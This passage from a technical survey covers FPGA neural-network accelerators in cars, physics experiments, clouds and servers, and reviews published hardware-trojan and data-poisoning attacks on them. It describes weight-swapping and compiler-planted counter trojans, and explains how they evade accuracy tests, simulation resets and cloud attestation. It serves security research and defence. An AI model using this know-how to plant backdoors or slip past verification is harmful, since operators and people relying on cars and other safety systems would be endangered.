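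AI Engines are also used outside FPGAs. eeNews Europe's *AMD moves to monolithic 6nm FPGA for edge AI automotive* reports that Versal has the same engines as Ryzen AI, AMD's line of processors with built-in neural units, which many laptops use. These laptops have the engines without the programmable logic that surrounds them in Versal.

### Cars

Subaru's EyeSight is the clearest case of a partly programmable chip in a mass-market safety system. It uses two cameras to monitor the road and can brake, steer to keep the car in its lane and adjust its speed. According to AMD's *Company to Integrate Stereo Camera and AI Inference*, the current version uses a Zynq UltraScale+, which combines Arm processors with programmable logic. Subaru switched from custom chips because it wanted a design that was easier to adapt and update. Microsoft and Positron have instead moved from FPGAs to custom chips.

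It is less clear whether the Zynq runs a neural network. EyeSight's basic task is to measure distance by comparing the images from its two cameras, and ordinary geometry is enough for that. If the cameras are 0.35 meters apart and each has a focal length of 1,400 pixels, an object whose horizontal position differs by 10 pixels between the two images is 0.35 × 1,400 ÷ 10 = 49 meters away. AMD calls EyeSight "AI-based", but it doesn't specify what the programmable logic computes or mention the Vitis AI DPU, the accelerator that Warnecke and colleagues attacked.

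For the next version, Subaru (2024) announced that it was working with AMD on circuits that would combine stereo vision with AI inference on a Versal AI Edge Gen 2 chip. It aims to use the chip in cars in the second half of the 2020s. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reported that AMD expected to start producing the chip in late 2025. Subaru does not appear to have confirmed that any car with the chip is on sale.

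If Subaru follows AMD's division of labor, most of the new neural network will run as software on AI Engines. The programmable logic would handle the cameras and perhaps the stereo matching. A fault in that logic could still cause a crash by producing a wrong distance, even when the network has correctly recognized a pedestrian.

An EyeSight error could kill someone if the car failed to brake, or cause a rear-end collision if it braked for an obstacle that wasn't there. The risk depends partly on whether another sensor checks the cameras, and accounts of this differ. AMD's representative told eeNews Europe that Subaru was using the new chip for cameras with "no lidar, no radar, no maps", but another AMD manager says in the company's case study that Subaru has combined radar with the cameras in EyeSight. Both could be right if they mean different models or functions. Radar would offer some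 protection against a tampered camera circuit, but little if the same chip processed both signals.

Speed is a smaller advantage in a car than at CERN. Researchers used hls4ml to build a prototype that labels every part of a road scene in about 5 milliseconds on a Zynq UltraScale+ board, using less than 30% of the chip. A car at 108 kilometers an hour travels 15 centimeters in that time. Cutting the delay to 5 microseconds would save almost all of that distance, but the car still travels a meter between pictures from a camera that takes 30 a second. Carmakers have other reasons to choose such a chip, including price, power and a long supply commitment. AMD has promised Subaru 15 years of supply, so these designs may stay in use long after data-center FPGAs of the same age are retired.

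AMD says that StradVision, which makes vision software for cars, has adapted its networks to the same chip, the Versal AI Edge Gen 2, for use by several carmakers. AMD's account does not mention a specific car on the road that uses this combination.

### Space, radio, medicine, industry and defense

Schulte and colleagues list more than a dozen uses of hls4ml outside the LHC, but few, if any, are in systems that an operator depends on every day.

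FPGAs are attractive in space mainly because they use little power. Researchers are using hls4ml to develop networks that would monitor the environment from satellites, but Schulte and colleagues do not report one in orbit. Radiation can flip an FPGA's configuration bits and so change its circuit. *Machine Learning on Heterogeneous, Edge, and Quantum Hardware for Particle Physics (ML-HEQUPP)* reports that hls4ml can now produce designs for radiation-hard FPGAs, which resist this. A satellite that discards dull images before transmission would have the same problem as the trigger at CMS, because nobody on the ground could recover a picture of a new wildfire that it wrongly threw away.

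The radio work includes a test of antennas that detect cosmic rays, fast particles from space. A neural network on an FPGA could decide quickly enough when each antenna should record. Commercial use is harder to establish. Altera lists wireless among VOLLO's markets but names no network operator. In a phone network, an error would probably slow or drop connections, which could be serious during an emergency call.

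A related prototype scans network traffic for malicious programs. It classifies a program in 44 nanoseconds and keeps up with a 100-gigabit connection. An attacker who could make its neural network overlook one particular program could get that program through, and everything else would appear to work normally.

Medical uses are also at the prototype stage. One network sorts white blood cells on an FPGA inside a frame grabber, the card that receives images from a camera, in a twelfth of the time a GPU takes. Another detects irregular heartbeats in an electrocardiogram and draws 1.655 watts. That would drain a one-watt-hour smartwatch battery in about 36 minutes, so the design is better suited to a bedside monitor. A missed irregular heartbeat could delay treatment and a misclassified cell might distort a test result, but doctors would usually have other evidence to catch either mistake.

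The closest thing to a commercial service in factories was Microsoft's FPGA edge device, which the company is retiring. A newer prototype uses microwaves to detect contamination in food and classifies each reading in 27 microseconds. Food on a conveyor belt moving at two meters a second travels about a twentieth of a millimeter in that time, so the classification is much faster than the line needs. An error would let contaminated food reach shops or cause good food to be thrown away.

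Fusion research has a stronger need for speed, because experimental reactors confine hot plasma with magnetic fields and disturbances in the plasma grow quickly. Researchers built a neural network on an FPGA that tracks these disturbances in more than 100,000 camera frames a second. The network takes 7.7 microseconds per frame, and the whole system takes 17.6 microseconds from image to result. If such a network controlled the magnets and its outputs were wrong, the plasma could escape control and damage the reactor. Researchers at Fermilab have built a similar demonstrator on an Intel Arria 10 that identifies the source of beam losses in a particle accelerator.

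Defense is the hardest field to assess, and the one where a wrong classification could most directly kill people. Altera also lists it as a market for VOLLO, again without naming a customer. The NSA's 2022 guidance confirms that US defense systems contain FPGAs, but most of those chips may process radar or radio signals without a neural network. Armed forces have good reasons to keep such details secret, so the lack of named deployments is weak evidence that there are none. Outsiders also cannot judge how many weapons or sensors a trojan could reach.

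## Trojan attacks demonstrated on FPGA neural network accelerators

Several research groups have built trojans into neural network accelerators and run them on real FPGA boards. The trojans worked and took up little extra circuitry. But the targets were image classifiers on development boards, not systems in service, and the researchers assumed an attacker who controls the accelerator's design or the software that generates it.

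Two of the demonstrated trojan attacks deserve the most attention because together they cover both ways of running a neural network on an FPGA. One targeted a soft processor and the other a dataflow design.

### Swapping weights in a traffic-sign reader

Warnecke and colleagues attacked AMD's Vitis AI DPU, a ready-made soft processor, on a ZCU104 development board. The DPU was running VGG-16, an image network they had trained to recognize German traffic signs. Their trojan made the network mistake a stop sign for a right-of-way sign whenever the picture contained a certain pattern.

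First, a designer, a supplier of IP cores or someone at the factory adds the trojan, a small circuit, to the accelerator. AMD encrypts the DPU source code it distributes, but the researchers argue that known weaknesses in the encryption standard would let an outsider alter the code. The circuit has room for replacement weights but doesn't contain any yet.

In the second stage, the attacker copies the network from a finished product, such as a car, and works out which weights to change. The trojan has little memory, so the changes have to be few. The researchers did this without the original training data, using 30 photographs of stop signs from their own city. They retrained only the network's last layer, minimizing

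error + λ Σ|δᵢ|

where δᵢ is the change to weight i and λ sets how heavily the changes count. The error term rewards the network for reading a plain stop sign correctly and a stop sign with the pattern as "right of way". The researchers then kept only the largest changes.

They also tried penalizing the number of changes instead of their total size. This needed only two altered weights, but both changes were large enough to shift many other weights' values when the software converted them to 8-bit numbers for the DPU. Suppose the weights run from −0.1 to 0.1. The conversion divides that range into 255 steps, and a weight of 0.05 lands on step 191. If the attacker raises a single weight to 0.4, the range widens and 0.05 lands on step 76. In the experiment, two altered weights became 43,739 in this way, far too many for the trojan to store. The penalty on total size produced seven altered weights,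 and there were still seven after the conversion.

In the third stage, the attacker loads the new weights into the product, along with the memory addresses of the weights they replace. This could happen remotely or during a workshop visit.

The last stage happens every time the network runs. As each portion of the weights arrives, the trojan compares that portion's address with the list. If the address matches, the trojan substitutes its own values before the calculation starts, without adding any clock cycles.

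Before the conversion to 8 bits, altering seven weights was enough for a 90% success rate. The attack needed more on the board, where the researchers settled on 30. This fooled the network on 78.15% of the stop signs with the pattern, and altering up to 100 weights raised the rate only to about 83%. Accuracy on ordinary signs stayed at about 94%, the same as for the unaltered network on the DPU, so a standard accuracy test would not have revealed the trojan. The trojan increased the size of the circuit by 0.24%.

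The researchers describe the 30 weights as 0.069% of the parameters. That must be a share of the last layer, which has about 44,000 weights (1,024 inputs times 43 outputs, one for each kind of sign), because the whole of VGG-16 has more than 14 million.

The pattern was a 50-by-50-pixel square in a 200-by-200-pixel image, or 6.25% of the picture. A smaller pattern would be easier to hide on a real sign, but one that covered 1% of the picture required altering 617 weights. The researchers added the pattern to image files, so the experiment doesn't show how well a sticker on a street sign would work through a car's camera.

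### Why checks on the model file fail

The trojan doesn't change the file on disk or the copy in external memory, so the file's checksum still matches. Tools that search a network for backdoors, for instance by looking for unusual shortcuts between two classes, also find nothing wrong because they examine the same unchanged copy.

A more promising check is to run the same 8-bit network in software and compare its answers with the accelerator's. Warnecke and colleagues suggest this but did not test it, and they warn that it would take many comparisons and would not reveal the pattern. On ordinary signs, the final labels would nearly always agree. Comparing the exact scores might work better, because an altered weight can change a score without changing which one is highest. They also suggest, but did not test, shuffling the order in which the weights reach the accelerator, so that the trojan's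 addresses no longer match the weights it is meant to change.

The researchers accept that the attacker needs a lot of access but think governments and multinational companies could get it. They add that separate people could do the two jobs without knowing the details of each other's work, and that an attacker could put the trojan in every car but load the dangerous weights into only a few.

The demonstration simplified the third stage by using a bitstream update. Someone who can load a new bitstream into a car's FPGA can replace the whole circuit, so they don't need an accomplice at the design stage. The experiment is good evidence that the swap works inside a commercial accelerator, but weaker evidence for the full four-stage attack, because it did not require getting the weights into a chip that cannot be loaded with a new circuit.

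### A counter planted by a compiler

In *FINN-Tro*, Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut (2026) attacked FINN, AMD's free tool for turning a trained network into a dataflow circuit design. They assumed an attacker who can change part of the compiler but has no access to the user's network or training data. This could be a dishonest employee on the development team, or someone who has broken into the computer where FINN runs.

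FINN converts the network into a graph of its layers. Later it chooses a hardware version of each layer and generates C++ code, which AMD's HLS tool translates into a circuit. The altered FINN compiler adds a few lines to the code for the last layer, which produces one score for each class. The extra circuit counts the images and, when the count meets the trigger condition, changes the scores just before the next part of the design picks the highest. The attack does not change the trained network or its weights.

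The researchers tested two networks on a PYNQ-Z1, a small FPGA board. One read handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and the other sorted small color pictures from CIFAR-10 into ten classes. Judging by their layer sizes, the first has about 269,000 one-bit weights and the second about 1.5 million. The trojan fired either on every fifth image or on the fifth image and all later ones.

| What the trojan did | When | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
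|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean design) | | 92.96% | 84.19% |
| Raised the score of class 3 | Every fifth image | 76.20% | 69.80% |
| Raised the score of class 3 | From the fifth image on | 10.12% | 10.00% |
| Swapped the scores of two classes | Every fifth image | 89.67% | 81.38% |
| Swapped the scores of two classes | From the fifth image on | 74.74% | 68.97% |
| Lowered the score of class 3 | Every fifth image | 91.43% | 83.29% |
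| Lowered the score of class 3 | From the fifth image on | 84.33% | 78.84% |

Simple arithmetic explains most of these results. If a network outputs "3" for every fifth image regardless of the input, about one in ten of those outputs is correct. Its expected accuracy on MNIST is therefore 0.8 × 92.96 + 0.2 × 10 = 76.4%, close to the measured figure. Swapping two classes makes about a fifth of the outputs wrong, and suppressing one class makes about a tenth wrong.

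The trojan increased lookup table use by up to 6.71% in the MNIST design and 2.50% in the larger CIFAR-10 design. Power stayed within 9 milliwatts and speed within 4% of the clean versions.

### Why FINN's check misses it

FINN can simulate a design to check it. Each simulation runs one input, compares the output with the correct one and resets the circuit. The trojan's counter goes from zero to one during the check, the output is correct, and the reset returns the counter to zero. The counter therefore never gets past one, however many different pictures an engineer tests this way. Running five pictures in a row without a reset would have exposed the trojan.

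An ordinary accuracy test on the board would also have exposed the trojan. The researchers ran images through the board in batches of 1,000, and the damage is obvious in their results. An engineer who expected 93% accuracy and measured 10% would not ship the product. The experiment therefore shows that FINN's simulation misses this trojan, but not that a company would miss it.

Ahmed and colleagues reply that they fixed the count at five to make the experiment easy to reproduce, and that an attacker could choose a higher count or a smaller change to the scores. They did not report results for such a version, but their argument about the count is sound, because counting to a million instead of five takes only 17 more flip-flops in a design that already has 20,000. At the speeds measured on the board, a trojan that started on the millionth image and stayed on would ruin every answer after 1.4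 seconds of continuous use on MNIST, or about eight minutes on CIFAR-10.

A trojan that fires only occasionally is harder to find but does less harm. If it forces the answer "3" on every Nth image, accuracy on MNIST falls by about 83/N percentage points. With N = 1,000, the loss is 0.08 points, which few tests would detect, but the attacker can't easily choose which image in each thousand is affected. A smaller change to the scores is also limited, because it changes the answer only on images where "3" already had nearly the highest score. Counter-based triggers are therefore better suited to sabotage than to making a system fail on one particular target. The researchers plan to try triggers that depend on the input and to test checking tools as a defense.

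The six trojans described in IEEE's *Hidden Weaknesses* reduce accuracy gradually, altering a network's most sensitive weights a little at a time so that the decline looks like normal drift. The paper ranks the weights by how much the network's error changes when one weight changes slightly (a partial derivative). It tests the trojans on an FPGA with LeNet-5, a small digit reader from the 1990s. IEEE's summary doesn't give the accuracy lost or the time it took, so it is hard to judge whether routine monitoring would have caught the trojans.

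### A neuron that never stops firing

In a spiking neural network, neurons exchange brief pulses called spikes, whose timing carries part of the information. Such networks can save power because a neuron does little until it fires. In *Input-Triggered Hardware Trojan Attack on Spiking Neural Networks*, Raptis, Kling and colleagues (2025) attached a trojan to a single neuron in such a network.

The trojan activates when a particular neuron produces a specific sequence of spikes. The attacker computes an input that makes the neuron produce that sequence. Computing the input took about two minutes in one simulated case. Once activated, the trojan makes the neuron fire at every time step from then on, whatever the input, and the extra spikes spread through the later layers.

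The researchers built this trojan on a ZCU104, the same type of board that Warnecke and colleagues used, with a network that recognizes the four suits of playing cards. Once they triggered the trojan, the network classified every card as hearts, and its accuracy fell from 85% to 25%. The trojan added 62 lookup tables to the design's 44,704, an increase of 0.138%, and used one more milliwatt of power. The researchers tested networks for handwritten digits, hand gestures and spoken digits only in simulation, where a single stuck neuron could cut accuracy by as much as 89 percentage points.

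An ordinary accuracy test would probably miss this trojan, because normal inputs don't produce the trigger. In the gesture simulation, the trigger sequence never occurred in any of the 1,341 recordings. Searching for the trigger is also difficult. Raptis and colleagues calculate that a complete search takes d × N × 2ᵈ inputs for a network with N neurons and a sequence of d time steps. With 1,790 neurons and ten steps, that is 18.3 million inputs, which would take one machine about 70 years at two minutes each. The group considers a smarter search and a filter for unusual inputs the most promising defenses, but did not try either.

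This attacker has more access than the attackers in the other two experiments. It is the company that sells the accelerator, supplies its compiler and trains the customer's network in its own cloud. It could simply hide a backdoor in the network's weights during training, unless the customer inspected them afterwards.

### An attack through the training data

*ShrinkBox* (Shahzad, Hanif and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on driver assistance that poisons the training data of a network that draws boxes around cars. Ahmed and colleagues discuss it alongside hardware trojans, but it involves no malicious circuit, and all the experiments ran on an Nvidia GPU, not an FPGA.

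A second network estimates each car's distance, mostly from the height of its box. The researchers approximated this relationship as

d = k/h + c

where d is the distance, h is the height of the box, and k and c are constants. Suppose k is 1,500 and c is zero. A car whose box is 100 pixels tall is then 15 meters away. If the box shrinks to 75 pixels, the car appears to be 20 meters away, and a collision warning may come too late. To cause this, the researchers put a picture of a Poké Ball on some of the cars in the training images and made the boxes around those cars slightly too small.

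The attack worked 96% of the time on one detector trained with 4% of the eligible cars poisoned. The average distance error on cars with the picture rose from 1.67 meters to as much as 5.51 meters, though the largest errors came from a detector trained with half of the eligible cars poisoned.

The result shows an easier way to cause the same kind of crash, since it requires access to the training data but not to the FPGA. It also suggests that a trojan in a car could do harm by making small changes to a measurement, without changing any label. Subaru's EyeSight would be a poor target for this exact method because it measures distance by comparing the images from two cameras.

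### The first attacks, 2018 to 2020

Clements and Lao (2018), in *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*, describe their work as the first research on hardware trojans in neural networks. Their attacker works at a supplier or factory and has a chip design with the weights built in, but not the owner's test data. The attacker picks an input, calculates which neurons to disturb and adds circuits that disturb them only for that input.

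In one test on MNIST, the researchers had to alter an average of only 0.03% of the neurons in the fifth layer, or about two out of 5,880. The network's answers to all the test images stayed the same. But they simulated everything on GPUs and did not build the circuit, so they could not measure its size or show that it would fit.

*Hu-Fu* (2018) placed its trojan in the adders that sum a neuron's inputs. Once the trojan is triggered, the adders treat some of the weights as zero, so the accelerator in effect runs a different network. In a simple simulation, the trojan added almost no overhead on an FPGA because the extra gate fit into a logic block the design already used.

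In *A Stealthy Hardware Trojan Exploiting the Architectural Vulnerability of Deep Learning Architectures* (Odetola, Mohammed and Hasan, 2019), the attacker is a contractor who turns a client's trained network into a circuit. The contractor receives some sample images for checking the circuit, and uses them to find values that rarely occur inside the network, which serve as the trigger. When one of these values occurs, the trojan replaces the next image with a stored one.

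The trojan fired on 20 of 1,000 images. If it fires independently on 2% of images, the chance that it never fires in a test of 100 images is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. A client who compared each answer with the software version's would therefore probably notice a difference, but one who checked only overall accuracy might not, since it would fall by at most two percentage points.

Odetola and colleagues propose defending against the attack by sending the contractor distorted sample images, so that the values inside the network are misleading, or by giving different layers to different contractors. They report no test of either defense. *FeSHI* (2021) used a similar statistical trigger, again on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

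*Practical Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Memory Trojaning* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) describes the attacker with the least access. This attacker knows nothing about the network and supplies only the memory controller, the circuit that moves data between the accelerator and outside memory. Accelerator makers often buy such circuits, so an attacker could realistically supply one.

The trojan first locates the picture, which makes up less than 1% of the data that the accelerator reads. The ratio of reads to writes is usually high in a network's last layer and much lower in the first layer of the next run, so when the ratio drops by a factor of more than 2,000, the trojan treats the next data as a new picture. It then looks for a fractal, a pattern whose small parts resemble one another. It reduces blocks of 8 by 8 pixels to black and white, compares them with a reference block and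 counts those that match closely. This works even if software has cropped or rotated the picture. Once triggered, the trojan either sets some of the network's intermediate results to zero, which causes random mistakes, or adds a patch to the picture that pushes the network toward a chosen answer.

Hu and colleagues simulated the accelerators and estimated that the trojan would take up no more than 0.0006% of the area on a custom chip. The share could be quite different on an FPGA.

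Later work targets other parts of the accelerator. *Hardware Trojan Attacks on the Reconfigurable Interconnections*, from 2024, attacks the connections between an FPGA accelerator's arithmetic units and proposes a defense. *HAMLOCK* splits its backdoor between the model and the chip. Other recent papers attack accelerators for transformers.

### How the targets compare with systems in service

The networks in these experiments are small and mostly old, and none of the board experiments above attacked a language model. A weight-swapping circuit could operate in Positron's Atlas, but it is unclear how much an attacker could achieve by changing a few dozen of a language model's billions of weights.

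The networks in use at CERN are smaller than those attacked in experiments. The MNIST network that Ahmed and colleagues attacked has more than 100 times as many weights as AXOL1TL, one of the anomaly detectors at CMS, had in 2024. Both are dataflow designs, though CMS built AXOL1TL with hls4ml instead of FINN, and it produces a single score instead of choosing among ten classes. The CMS networks also process far more inputs, at 40 million crossings a second. At that rate, a 20-bit counter would trigger a trojan after 26 milliseconds, early in almost any test. Keeping the trojan inactive for a full day would require a 42-bit counter, which is still a tiny circuit.

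Cars are harder to compare with these experiments. EyeSight's chip belongs to the same family as the one on the ZCU104, but it may not run a neural network, let alone the Vitis AI DPU. In trading, Myrtle.ai's VOLLO runs recurrent networks, which none of the experiments covered.

The evidence that the trojans are stealthy is also incomplete. It consists mainly of small overheads and, for some trojans, normal results on ordinary tests. The weight-swapping trojan, the compiler's counter and the stuck neuron were never tested with a tool designed to find trojans. Researchers are working on such tools; *Hardware-Accelerated Line-Rate Bitstream Screening for Secure FPGA Reconfiguration* (2026), for example, is about checking bitstreams before an FPGA loads them. Until someone tries such tools on these attacks, the small overheads only suggest that detection would be difficult.

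The table leaves out the attack through training data, which changed no hardware.

| Attack | Board | Model | Access assumed | Effect | Extra circuitry | Nearest real deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clements and Lao | None, simulated on GPUs | Two seven-layer networks, 80,000 to 100,000 neurons | Chip design with its weights | Wrong answer for a chosen input | Not measured | Anomaly detectors at CMS, which also have fixed weights |
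| Odetola and colleagues | Not named | LeNet and a CIFAR-10 network | Contractor's access to the network and sample images | Replaced an image after 2% of inputs | 0.9% and 2.1% more lookup tables | None known |
| Hu and colleagues | None, simulated | Standard image networks, such as VGG and ResNet | Memory controller only | Random or chosen wrong answers | Up to 0.0006% of a custom chip | EyeSight, if it runs a neural network |
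| Warnecke and colleagues | ZCU104 | VGG-16, over 14 million weights | Design or factory, then the finished product | Misread 78.15% of stop signs with the pattern | 0.24% | EyeSight, which has the same family of chip |
| Raptis and colleagues | ZCU104 | Small spiking network with four classes | Accelerator, compiler, training and data | Accuracy fell from 85% to 25% | 0.138% more lookup tables | None known |
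| Ahmed and colleagues | PYNQ-Z1 | 269,000 and 1.5 million one-bit weights | Compiler only | Accuracy fell to about 10% | Up to 6.71% and 2.50% more lookup tables | Anomaly detectors at CMS, built with a similar tool |

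## Who could insert a trojan into each deployment

In most deployments, the people best placed to insert a trojan are the operator's engineers and the companies that supply the circuit, its parts or its compiler. Outsiders would usually have to break into the build or update system first. Cloud customers can load their own circuits onto rented FPGAs, but AWS and Azure rent out whole chips, so a malicious customer doesn't share a chip with anyone else's neural network. Nobody has publicly confirmed a trojan in an FPGA in service, though few owners could find one.

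The table follows the bitstream from design to chip. Some entries for the server, the trading system and the car are inferences from how the vendors describe their products.

| Deployment | Who writes the design | Tools and bought-in parts | Who compiles it | Who signs it | Who can load it | What gets checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's own fleet (Microsoft) | Microsoft's engineers | Standard FPGA tools, some bought cores | Microsoft, daily | Unclear | Microsoft | Regression tests, trials in production |
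| Rented cloud FPGA (AWS, Azure) | The customer or another supplier | AMD tools, the cloud's own circuitry, any third-party cores | The customer, then the cloud | AWS for its own images, unclear for Azure | The customer | Rules that protect the cloud |
| Bought server (Positron's Atlas) | Positron | Altera chips, BittWare cards | Positron | Unclear | Positron through updates, perhaps the owner | The buyer's own tests |
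| Scientific instrument (CMS) | Physicists and engineers | hls4ml, AMD tools | The experiment | Unclear | The experiment's operators | Comparison with software, selection rates |
| Trading system (VOLLO) | Myrtle.ai, sometimes with the firm's engineers | AMD or Altera tools | Myrtle.ai or the firm | Unclear | The firm | Tests on past market data, order limits |
| Car (Subaru's EyeSight) | Subaru and its suppliers | AMD tools, unknown cores | Subaru or a supplier | Unclear | The factory, a workshop or an update service | Safety tests |

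### One build system for a whole fleet

*Hyperscale FPGA Engineering Systems at Microsoft* (Rydberg, Emas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft develops its FPGA circuits much as it develops cloud software. Engineers keep their code in Git, which records each change and the account that made it. Automated pipelines compile the code every day and run large sets of regression tests, which check that existing features still work. Microsoft then tries new FPGA images on real applications in contained parts of its production systems, and relies on these trials more than on the earlier tests.

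This makes some trojans easier to catch or remove. A dishonest engineer who adds one to the source code leaves a record that colleagues can read. A trojan added only to a finished bitstream disappears when Microsoft replaces that bitstream with a newer build.

Frequent replacement also limits trojans that count requests, because loading a new image resets the counter. Suppose Microsoft tried each image for a day at 1,000 requests a second, then used it for two weeks. The trial would process 86.4 million requests, enough to fill any counter of up to 26 bits. The two weeks of use would process 1.2 billion, too few to fill a 31-bit counter. To get through the trial and still trigger during use, the trojan would need a counter of 27 to 30 bits. A trojan triggered by a particular input does not have these limits.

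But the pipeline also lets an attacker reach many circuits from one place. Someone who altered the compiler, as Ahmed and colleagues did with FINN, could put a trojan into every new image without leaving a trace in Git. Attackers have done this to ordinary software. In an attack discovered in 2020, malware on a build server at the network-management company SolarWinds replaced one source file during compilation. SolarWinds signed the result, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. Daily compiles would not have helped, because the malware would have made the same swap every day. Compiling the code on a separate system and comparing the bitstreams could expose such tampering, provided the tools produce identical output each time.

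The error-correcting circuitry on Microsoft's Catapult boards would not have removed a trojan either, because the trojan would have been part of the configuration that the circuitry restored.

Few outsiders seem to supply complete circuits for this fleet. Putnam, a Microsoft engineering manager, says in the talk *Think Different* (2024) that third-party programs "largely failed". Brainwave's control processor was a bought core, though. Putnam also says that servers installed in 2014 were still running ten years later. If older boards get new images less often, a trojan could survive longer on them.

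### What AWS and Azure check

A cloud customer compiles a circuit into a design checkpoint, a file in the FPGA vendor's format that describes the circuit before it is converted into a bitstream. On AWS, the customer's part of the chip is separate from the shell, a block of AWS circuitry that connects the FPGA to the server. According to AWS, the current shell leaves the customer 88% of the chip's resources.

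The customer uploads the checkpoint with a manifest, a small file that describes it. AWS confirms that the checkpoint's cryptographic hash matches, that the design uses a valid shell and that its clock settings are legal. It also rejects two kinds of circuitry that AWS lists in its documentation:

- **Restricted blocks.** These include ICAP, through which a circuit can rewrite the FPGA's configuration, and SYSMON, which measures the chip's voltage and temperature.
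- **Combinatorial loops.** In these circuits, a signal feeds back into its own input without passing through a flip-flop. Such a loop can switch billions of times a second and draw enough power to disturb the rest of the chip.

If the design passes, AWS generates, encrypts and signs the bitstream, according to the *Amazon FPGA Images (AFIs) Guide*. The customer gets an identification number and uses it to request the image on a rented machine. Customers of the first-generation service never saw the bitstream, according to an answer on AWS re:Post's *aws f1 instance generates afis*.

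Azure follows a similar process, which it calls attestation. The customer needs permission to use the service. After the customer uploads a checkpoint, three sets of checks run in parallel. Microsoft's *FPGA attestation for Azure NP-Series VMs (Preview)* gives times of 30 minutes for a 300-megabyte file and an hour for 1.6 gigabytes. Azure returns a bitstream and a second file that points to a copy in Microsoft's storage. The customer's machine uses the second file to load the circuit, so examining the returned bitstream doesn't prove what the FPGA has loaded. The service rejects designs that connect to the card's network ports, and customers have no access to the card's management functions, according to Microsoft.

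These checks protect the cloud's equipment but barely test whether a neural network gives correct answers. A trojan made from a twenty-bit counter and an extra gate uses ordinary flip-flops and lookup tables, with no restricted block or loop. If the customer's compiler added the trojan, the checkpoint already contains it when the customer computes the hash, so the hash matches.

Customers also have to trust the cloud provider, which could add malicious circuitry while turning a design into a bitstream. *A Tenant Side Compilation Solution for Cloud FPGA Deployment*, by Panoff, Ahmed and colleagues, describes this risk and proposes that customers compile and check designs on their own computers, using a small program from the provider. The provider must be able to confirm that a design passed the check without seeing the design.

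Let H be the hash of the bitstream and R the hash of the check results. The program combines them with the exclusive-or operation, which gives 1 where two bits differ, and sends the cloud H ⊕ R. The cloud knows what results an acceptable design should produce, so it can compute R and recover H:

(H ⊕ R) ⊕ R = H

If H is 1010 and R is 0110, the program sends 1100, and the cloud combines that with 0110 to get 1010. A trusted circuit on the FPGA needs H to decrypt the bitstream. If a check gives the wrong result, the cloud computes the wrong H and the FPGA rejects the design. This would make it much harder for the cloud to add a trojan, but a trojan in the customer's code or IP cores would still pass unless a rule detected it.

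### Buying a circuit from a stranger

A customer who buys a finished design on AWS Marketplace has even less to inspect. According to a copy of an older AWS FAQ, buyers see neither the source code nor the bitstream, and developers may use third-party IP cores. The seller bundles the FPGA image with a software image. AWS scans the software image and reviews the listing, but under the published steps the seller does the final testing. A buyer can run test inputs, but they would miss a trojan whose trigger isn't among them.

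Withdrawing a bad image is also slow. Its owner can revoke other accounts' permission to load it, or make it private and then delete it. According to AWS, neither step affects FPGAs that have already loaded the image, so a trojan would keep running until each customer cleared or reloaded the chip or gave up the machine.

### Sharing an FPGA

No large cloud provider is known to run unrelated customers' circuits side by side on one FPGA, though many research papers assume this setup. *Security Risks Due to Data Persistence in Cloud FPGA Platforms* (2024) reported that cloud vendors gave each FPGA to one user at a time and that sharing had only been proposed. The smallest FPGA machine in AWS's current range comes with one whole FPGA, according to AWS's *Announcing the general availability of Amazon EC2 F2.6xlarge* (2025). Azure also rents out whole FPGAs.

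Customers use the same chip one after another. According to the data-persistence paper, an earlier user's data can remain in the memory attached to an FPGA if the cloud doesn't erase it. AWS cleared this memory on its first-generation machines, but not every platform did. Leftover data could reveal a private model or its inputs, but it would not let the next customer plant a trojan in the previous one's circuit.

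If clouds did allow sharing, a neural network could itself be used to attack other circuits on the chip. *PWNN* (Xu, Meschkov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, used one to cause errors in a neighboring AES encryption circuit. The two circuits had no data connection on the chip but shared its power supply.

The network has one layer and one-bit weights. Its circuit compares each input bit with a weight and outputs 1 if they match, then counts the matches. If the weights are 1111, the input 1010 gives 1010 and 0101 gives 0101, so alternating between them flips all four outputs every time. The researchers trained the weights and two input images together to maximize the number of flips throughout the circuit. Each flip uses power, and many at once make the supply voltage dip. Signals then travel more slowly, and some reach the cipher's flip-flops after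 the clock tick that should have stored them.

The attacker encrypts the same text twice, once normally and once during a voltage dip. If the dip causes a fault late in the cipher, comparing the two results rules out most possible values for parts of the secret key. After enough pairs, only one key remains. Under favorable conditions, the attack gathered the necessary pairs in under a second on the Karlsruhe team's boards, a PYNQ-Z2 and a ZCU104.

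The design passed the checks in AMD's standard tools because its circuitry is that of a normal FINN network and only certain inputs make it draw so much power. Xu and colleagues did not submit it to AWS or Azure, so the claim that it would also pass their checks is an inference. They also replaced the usual input connection with a controller that could switch rapidly between the two images. They trained the network to cause bit flips instead of giving correct answers, so it ran like any other network but did no useful task.

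Neural networks are much harder to harm in this way than ciphers. *Neighbors From Hell* (Boutros, Hall and colleagues, 2020) attacked an image classifier on a Stratix 10 with circuits that filled about a third of the chip's logic. Even the strongest attack did not reduce the classifier's accuracy at its normal clock speed. The classifier could also run 18% to 31% faster without losing accuracy. A classifier gives the same answer as long as the same score remains the highest, but a single wrong bit can spoil a cipher's output and reveal part of its key.

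The attack in *Hacking the Fabric* (2024) comes closer to planting a trojan. It corrupts another user's bitstream while the bitstream is being loaded onto a shared FPGA. The errors stay in the circuit after the attack ends and make its calculations wrong.

*Methods for Security and Functional Safety in Reconfigurable AI Accelerators* (Meyers, 2026) shows that voltage sensors on an FPGA can recover images and sounds that a neural network is processing. AWS bans the chip's built-in voltage monitor, but the Karlsruhe researchers also made sensors from ordinary wiring and flip-flops. This work could matter even on a chip with only one customer if the design contains IP cores from several suppliers, because the cores share a power supply and a malicious one could use the same methods against the rest. The thesis also uses on-chip sensors for defense, to detect hardware faults and unusual inputs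 while a network runs.

### Bought servers, instruments, trading systems and cars

The vendor is the main point of access to a bought server. An attacker inside Positron's build or update system could insert a trojan into all 2,720 of its FPGAs at Oracle with one bitstream. The buyer's best test would be to run the same model on a GPU and compare the two sets of scores for each possible next token. Rounding normally causes small differences, so the buyer would have to look for large differences. The test would still miss a trojan whose trigger didn't occur during the test.

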